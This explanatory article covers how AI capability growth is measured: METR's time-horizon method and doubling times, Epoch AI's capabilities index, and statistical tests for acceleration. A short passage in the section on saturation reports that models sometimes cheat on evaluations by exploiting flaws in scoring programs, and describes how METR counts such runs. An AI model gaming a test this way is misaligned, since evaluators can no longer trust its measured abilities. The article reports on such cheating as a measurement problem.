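# How fast AI capabilities are improving, and how to plan when forecasts disagree

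## What it means to say that AI capability doubles

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the best AI models improve at the work people give them. An AI model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a company trains on very large amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Researchers, companies and newspapers now mostly state the pace as a doubling time, which is how long a measured quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. Published doubling times range from about three months to about seven. Forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to the 2050s, partly because people mean different things by "doubles", "capability" and "human-level".

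Most measurement starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Models soon solve nearly all of the tasks, which researchers call saturation. A better model can then no longer score visibly higher, and somebody has to write a harder test whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. This left no consistent set of scores for drawing a long-term trend line, according to the Second Thoughts newsletter essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

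### Where the seven months came from

The best-known doubling claim comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025), a paper from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests leading models. To get around saturation, the researchers put models from 2019 onwards on one scale, using human working time as the measure of difficulty. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of these and had the models attempt the same tasks. From each model's successes and failures, they estimated its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when the paper came out, had a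 horizon of about 50 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

The estimated doubling time has changed slightly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the original value, 212 days. The paper's current version gives 207 days, and METR's update of January 2026 gives 196.

When METR announced the result in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that capabilities were increasing very rapidly "in some sense" and that the link to real-world impact was unclear. Some news coverage was less careful. In February 2026, the news page of Coast FM, a British radio station, reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months. The Indian Express carried an account that described the chart as tracking tasks AI can complete "reliably",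 although the chart uses a 50% success rate. When Kwa and colleagues required 80% success instead, the horizons were four to six times shorter, though they doubled at nearly the same rate. Second Thoughts complained that many readers took the paper to predict human-level AI within five years. The paper's extrapolation was that AI might within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if the results carried over to real software work.

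### The arithmetic, and what the endpoints do to it

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. A familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubled at regular intervals. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

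Suppose a quantity stands at h₁ on one date and at h₂ after Δt days. The doubling time is then

T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(h₂/h₁)

The ratio ln(h₂/h₁) / ln 2 is the number of doublings between the two dates, so the formula divides the days elapsed by the number of doublings. A doubling time of T days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/T) per year.

For example, METR's January 2026 table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. That is a 5.3-fold rise, or 2.4 doublings, in 273 days, which means a doubling time of about 113 days and roughly ninefold growth per year.

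The same calculation can start from an earlier model, GPT-4, which was released on 14 March 2023 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in the same table. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose 91-fold in 986 days, which is 6.5 doublings at about 151 days each, or a factor of about 5 per year. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time is 174 days. The arithmetic is correct in each case. Every pair of models would give the same doubling time if growth were perfectly steady and the measurements exact, but the results differ, so they depend partly on the choice of endpoints.

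METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, rather than using only two points, so that one unusual model doesn't determine the slope. The result still depends on the start date chosen. In the January 2026 update, the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models. The 89-day figure also depends on the test used, as it was 109 days on METR's older set of tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so the January values are more useful as a worked example than as current estimates.

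The differences compound, even though they look modest in days. The table below starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and assumes that each rate holds for two years.

| Doubling time | Models METR fitted | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | about 70 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 48-fold | about 250 hours |
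| 89 days | since 2024 | 17-fold | 290-fold | about 1,600 hours |

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, so after two years the same starting point leads to tasks that take less than two weeks, a month and a half, or more than nine months, depending on the row. Anyone who plans around AI is in effect picking a row, and an organisation whose plans suit the top row could be badly unprepared if the bottom one proves correct.

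### How uncertain the measurements are

METR gives a confidence interval for every horizon in its table. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in a stated share of the repetitions, usually 95%. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet still at 60 minutes, the formula gives a doubling time of 182 days for the lower figure and 76 days for the higher one.

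That exaggerates the doubt about the trend, because the formula depends only on the ratio h₂/h₁. If the tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the factor cancels. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, supports this view. Errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and would not cancel.

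Measurements are even less reliable at the top of the scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could establish an upper limit. METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three values in the last column of the table are far above that limit. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

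### Why capability itself has no unit

People describe several things besides task length as doubling, so the claim that "AI doubles every N months" has no meaning unless it specifies what is doubling. Training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, also grows exponentially, but it is an input, and doubling it may improve a model a lot or a little. The price of a given level of performance falls, so it is more natural to measure its halving time, and it can fall even when the best models aren't improving. Revenue can double because models improved or because more firms bought existing ones.

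Index scores do not double in any useful sense. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which models gain points over time, but the zero of that scale is a convention. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when Epoch AI first built the index and scores 150 now, only because Epoch AI changed the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives this example and compares such scores with degrees Celsius, since 2°C is warmer than 1°C but not twice as hot.

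Lewis's larger argument is that no measure of AI capability has a trustworthy vertical axis. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which one unit represents the same amount of improvement everywhere. Test scores don't provide that even for people. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better. The score has to track what the test measures, and that has to track what we care about. Loose links between them are enough for ranking, but nowhere near enough for saying how much better one result is than another.

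Time horizons can literally double, unlike the other measures, since minutes have a true zero and ten minutes is twice five. But that is a doubling of human time, and Lewis shows that treating it as a doubling of capability leads to strange results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over 5 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between those two models would be bigger than all previous progress in AI, which hardly anyone believes. The obvious fix is to count each doubling as one equal step, which turns the steepening curve into a straight line, much like the one on Epoch AI's index. Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with a different axis, and the data can't show which is right.

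A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About three of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 in the example above fall within the 2-to-30-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

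The measured rate of AI progress depends heavily on the measure used. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Between the same two models, the horizon on METR's scale rose 90-fold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Neither result is wrong. The likely explanation for the difference is that perplexity captures only the first phase of training, while most of OpenAI's gains in those years came from later phases.

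Lewis calls his conclusion a counsel of despair, which may be a little too strong. A hospital or a software firm usually needs to know whether a model can do a particular job often enough to be useful, and rarely needs to know how much more capable the model has become in general. A statement about task length gives at least some indication of whether the model can do that job, if it specifies the success rate and the kind of task.

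### The milestones that forecasts refer to

A growth rate gives a date only when someone names a target, and the most popular target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is also the vaguest. Second Thoughts defines AGI as AI capable of replacing most workers, or at least most remote workers. An account carried by The Indian Express defines it as machines capable of doing most of what a skilled human can do. The remote-worker version leaves out physical work. Other versions differ on whether the AI must cover most occupations or all of them, whether it must match a typical professional or the best, and whether it must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same AI models over the next decade can therefore give AGI dates many years apart.

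Two narrower milestones are defined by what a leading AI company would choose if forced to. An AI is an automated coder if the company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. It is a superhuman AI researcher if the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The researcher milestone is harder to reach, because research includes deciding which experiments are worth the computing time as well as writing the code for them. Neither milestone requires skill in fields such as law or plumbing, so both could arrive well before AGI on the broader definitions.

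Forecasters care about these two because they might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same faster. This term is also used in different ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Under that definition, a coding assistant that saves a researcher an afternoon already counts to some degree. The Indian Express describes a closed loop in which each model trains a better one until the result far surpasses human intelligence. A person could therefore believe that recursive self-improvement has begun in OpenAI's sense but will never happen in the sense the Indian Express describes.

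None of these milestones is defined by a task length in hours. Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend to a horizon of one working month and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Whether a model with that horizon would be an automated coder, AGI, or neither is a separate judgement that doesn't depend on the trend line.

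## How METR measures task length and its doubling time

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. It then fits a second curve to the time horizons of different models to estimate the doubling time. Most disputes about METR's chart concern a choice in one of these steps.

### Tasks and human times

Kwa and colleagues took their original 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a varied set of software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 for the study. These are called software atomic actions (SWAA) and take people between one and 30 seconds. Without these short tasks, the trend line could not have reached back to 2019, because models from before 2023 could do little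 that took longer.

One of the three-second tasks is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working only from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run many times faster without changing what it does. A computer can score every task.

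METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a single very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

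METR leaves failed human attempts out of its estimates of task length, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The people who would have needed the longest are probably the most likely to give up, so the hard tasks may look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, the models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

Task length also depends on who is timed. METR timed people who had never seen the code before, whereas most professionals work on projects they know well. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on a few real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could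 finish in two hours. A manager who thinks of an experienced employee instead will expect too much. On OpenAI's own research tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded only 46% of the time in October 2026.

### From repeated attempts to a curve

The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results of each action. METR originally ran each model about eight times on every task and now runs it six times, up to a limit on computation and time. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

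METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and each doubling of task length multiplies them by exp(−β). If β is 0.6, for example, the odds fall by about 45% per doubling.

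METR fits h and β to all of a model's successes and failures together. Failures on five-minute tasks can therefore lower the horizon, which is not the length of the longest task the model has completed. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR weights each one by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen variants of one problem then count as four tasks.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data METR might have collected. METR draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve to this new sample, repeats the procedure 10,000 times and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The intervals therefore reflect METR's choice of tasks and random variation between runs,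 but not errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including those errors widens the intervals by 14%.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

On tasks around the length of its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its horizon on the old suite. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest, so trying again would help with only a minority of them.

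Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about rapid AI progress, objects to the 50% success threshold. Few employers would accept a worker who failed at half their tasks, and a chart based on that threshold can make AI look ready for jobs nobody would give it.

METR doesn't use a much higher success threshold mainly because a 99% horizon would be hard to measure. It would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to time people accurately. If two in every hundred short tasks also had a broken scoring program, a perfect model would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. METR also expects the trend to look similar at higher thresholds, because it does at 80%, where the original paper found a doubling time of 204 days.

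The logistic curve does imply a horizon for any success rate, and for high rates it can be startlingly short. On the old suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so

β = ln 4 / log₂(289/27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.4

At 95% success the odds are 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.94. Dividing by the unrounded β of 0.405 gives 7.3, so the 95% horizon is 7.3 halvings below 289 minutes, or about two minutes. METR does not report this figure, which comes only from extending the formula to 95%. A model that can complete nearly five-hour tasks half the time sounds much less impressive if it can dependably complete only two-minute tasks.

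However, the two-minute estimate is very sensitive to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons and to the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5 the gap was almost elevenfold, well above the four- to sixfold gaps in the original paper. With a more typical fivefold gap, β would be about 0.6 and the 95% horizon about nine minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explores a different curve, on which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. That curve would put Opus 4.5's 95% horizon at about 21 minutes, but it would also put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, far above METR's 27, so it is probably too generous in this case.

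Opus 4.5's unusually flat curve may be partly noise. Nguyen and Fithian tested several ways of fitting METR's data by hiding some of the results and checking how well each method predicted them. A version that gives every model the same β, which Barry had earlier tried for METR, beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. If all models share one β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate and the 80% series adds no information about the pace.

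Marcus's objection was stronger in 2025 than the original paper suggests. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's 80% horizons of 20 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. From o3 to Opus 4.5, about seven months later, the 50% horizon on the old suite tripled, from 94 to 289 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. A firm that needed an 80% success rate would have noticed little change that year. But the gap did not keep widening. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours on METR's chart. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so the ratio between the two looks much like the one in the original paper.

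Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to which jobs a firm can safely leave to a model. A firm deciding that should look at the 80% horizon or, better, test the model on the firm's own work. His objection weakens the doubling-time estimate much less.

### The series so far

The table shows METR's time horizons for some of the models that shaped the trend. The old suite is METR's original set of tasks, and the new suite is the one it introduced in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1. The values up to Opus 4.5 predate the March 2026 correction.

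| Model | Released | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
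| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | – | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026 and has added no later model since. Some people now estimate the horizons of newer models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but these are inferences from other tests.

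The straight line that gives the doubling time has the form

log₂ h = a + b · (release date in days)

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. The original paper's estimate is 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. Release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth is therefore a finding, since nothing in the method guarantees it.

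METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than steady growth by a fixed number of minutes, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster and faster towards infinity at a particular date. METR did not adopt an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the data showed no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling. For the same reason, the exponential's good fit is not evidence against a future slowdown.

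The measured doubling time depends a good deal on which tasks METR uses. Kwa and colleagues repeated the measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, using engineers' estimates of how long each would take. There the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. This is possibly because the engineers underestimated how long the easier problems would take an outsider, which would understate the horizons of the weaker, earlier models and make progress look faster. Within METR's own tasks, models do worse on "messier" ones, such as those that are novel or take place in a changing environment, but they have improved about as fast on these as on the tidier ones.

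### The new suite and the correction

By the end of 2025, the best models were solving most of METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch changed some individual results, but METR attributes most of the difference in horizons to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

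| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite. The 196 days in the right column therefore combines old values for those models with new values for later ones. The other two rows fall by about a fifth. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the start of a line and raising its end makes it steeper, so much of the apparent speed-up between the two columns comes from the change of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but considers the new suite better overall.

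Both columns still show shorter doubling times for more recent models. There was already a hint of this in the original paper, where o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* interprets the new results as about tenfold growth per year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth per year means a doubling time of about 110 days, noticeably longer than METR's 89.

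On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when the data are thin. The wrong penalty can move the 50% point. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) shows that the fix lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

The correction has a modest effect on the doubling time. If it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet unchanged, the doubling time between those two models would be 130 days instead of 113. The January figures of 131 and 89 days are therefore probably too short, by days or weeks rather than months.

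Later results give a rough idea of the current pace. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. If Mythos Preview's true horizon is longer than 16 hours, the doubling time is shorter. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is a little over three months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports a doubling every four months. Four months is a reasonable working figure for 2023 to early 2026, and is clearly shorter than the seven months that made the chart famous.

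The newest models have little influence on METR's trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents are changing the software business, describes METR's fitting rule as leaving out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule is sensible because those measurements are unreliable, but dropping points because they are too high can also make growth look slower than it is.

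### Where the scale runs out

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, so one extra success among them raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. If those tasks alone set the horizon and β were 0.6, raising the success rate from 50% to 70% would multiply the horizon by about 2.7. The shorter tasks make the curve somewhat more stable, but if a model solves nearly all of them, they can't show where it would begin to fail.

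The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR measured people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. Measuring more would be slow and expensive, because METR would have to pay several specialists to spend days on each problem, and some of them would fail to solve it. But the best models are now in this part of the scale, where the human times are largely experts' guesses.

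The interval for Opus 4.6 shows how much this matters. It runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The measurement alone therefore can't show whether the model was on trend or more than half a year ahead or behind. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* still treats the 12-hour estimate as a real surprise. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. That reaction seems fair, because errors that affect both models largely cancel in the comparison.

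METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the new suite "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. In August, METR's tracking page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a published horizon. METR warns that the page's chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, so the lack of a new high point does not show that progress has stopped.

Cheating also complicates the measurement, because a model may get the required score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR checks runs by hand, which can reveal cheating, but it must still decide how to count those runs. Counting one as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Leaving the run out avoids both errors but removes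 data, and it may remove the hardest tasks most often. In June 2026, METR calculated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under three treatments of cheating and got three different values, none of which it considered robust.

METR has responded by building harder tests. The November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and concentrates on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America describes an updated time-horizon chart with much longer tasks, on which some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The report also includes open-ended tasks whose answers a program can't simply check. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

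Fitting the logistic curve in the original method requires a clear success or failure for every run. When the work consists of choosing what is worth testing, someone has to decide what counts as success, so a horizon for such work would depend on the judges as well as on the model.

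## Other measures of the pace and whether they agree

METR's time horizon is based on one organisation's tasks, nearly all in software, and most are now too easy for the best models. Measures based on other tests can show whether the rapid growth appears only on METR's tasks. They generally show that progress in software and mathematics has been fast since 2024, but they give conflicting evidence on whether it sped up again in 2026.

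### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by linking many benchmarks. Scores from models tested on both old and new benchmarks show how much harder one benchmark is than another, so the index can place all the models on one scale. An examiner could compare two classes that sat different papers in much the same way, using the marks of a few pupils who sat both.

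Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistics behind the index. They treat capability as a latent trait, a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that would explain the scores. Their formula predicts the score of model m on benchmark b:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which METR's curve also uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is large when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. If α_b is 4, a model scores 88% when its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and 12% when it is half a unit below.

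Capability and difficulty depend on each other, because a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models fail it and a model counts as capable if it passes difficult benchmarks. So a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimates don't use release dates, so any steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores.

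Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows some of the models that set a new record, based on Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
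| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Leading AI models are now overtaken sooner than they used to be. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for roughly a year, and the longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

A single number doesn't show how models differ across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark but worse on GeoBench, a test of image understanding on which Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Lewis compares the index to IQ, and as with IQ, a rise near the top of the scale may not be the same improvement as an equal rise lower down.

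### How points turn into doublings

The ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points a year while time horizons grow exponentially, but the two can still describe the same progress. METR's curve predicts success from the logarithm of a model's horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. The ECI formula predicts it from capability minus difficulty, so capability plays the same role as the logarithm of the horizon. If the two measures rank models in about the same way, adding a fixed number of ECI points multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor.

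Ho and colleagues checked this against METR's data. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with a known horizon and tested it on the rest. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, which means that capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A doubling then takes ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units of capability. On the paper's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 units and GPT-5 has 2.65. That gap of 0.84 units is 20 points on the published index, so a doubling of the 50% horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points.

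Five points per doubling is a convenient round figure. It should work about as well for the 80% horizon, which doubled at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon in METR's original data. A gain of 15 points a year then means three doublings a year, or one every four months. At 4.5 points per doubling, the same gain means one doubling about every 3.6 months.

This matches METR's recent pace, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's horizons. If both series rise steadily over the same years, converting one into the other will roughly reproduce METR's growth rate.

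The rule also becomes less reliable with each new model, because it is based on models with horizons of a few hours at most. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the index, but their horizons in METR's January 2026 table are 214 and 320 minutes. The rule worked well from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, when the index rose by five points and the horizon slightly more than doubled. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd tried a similar conversion on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's internal version of the index, and got a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about six. METR could later establish only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its chart put the 80% horizon at four hours. The error in the 80% horizon equals about two months of progress, which is tolerable for one model but could grow.

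The relationship between a model's score on Epoch AI's index and the length of software task it can finish may also change over time. As models solve the easier benchmarks, only the hardest ones still separate the leaders, and Todd's best guess is that mathematics strongly affects scores at the top of the index. A model might gain five more points, mainly in mathematics, without being able to finish much longer software tasks.

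### Testing for a change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI found that between December 2021 and December 2025, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. It describes this as a 90% acceleration, but these slopes come from a slightly corrected fit and give about 85%. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and with companies' heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

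Epoch AI looked for the break by trying 5,000 possible dates, fitting two straight lines that meet at each date, and keeping the date with the smallest errors. A bent line can always fit at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable parameters, so statisticians compare the two using scores that penalise extra parameters. Two such scores are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), on which lower is better. The straight line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, and the bent line scored 43.6 and 47.0. The AIC difference favours the bent line by about 13 to 1, and the BIC difference by about 6 to 1.

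Those odds come from only 17 record-setting models, although the full dataset has 149. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line still scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The ratio of the new pace to the old one ranged from 1.3 to 3.1, and the date of the break ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. A break in that period is likely, but the data don't show whether the pace rose by about a third or tripled.

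This kind of test is prone to false alarms. Ho and colleagues ran a simpler version of it on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. When the pace really did double, the test usually detected it within two or three months. On the real data, it estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for calling it an acceleration.

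Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter check, fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier models and measuring how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the test can't rule out a pace that keeps rising.

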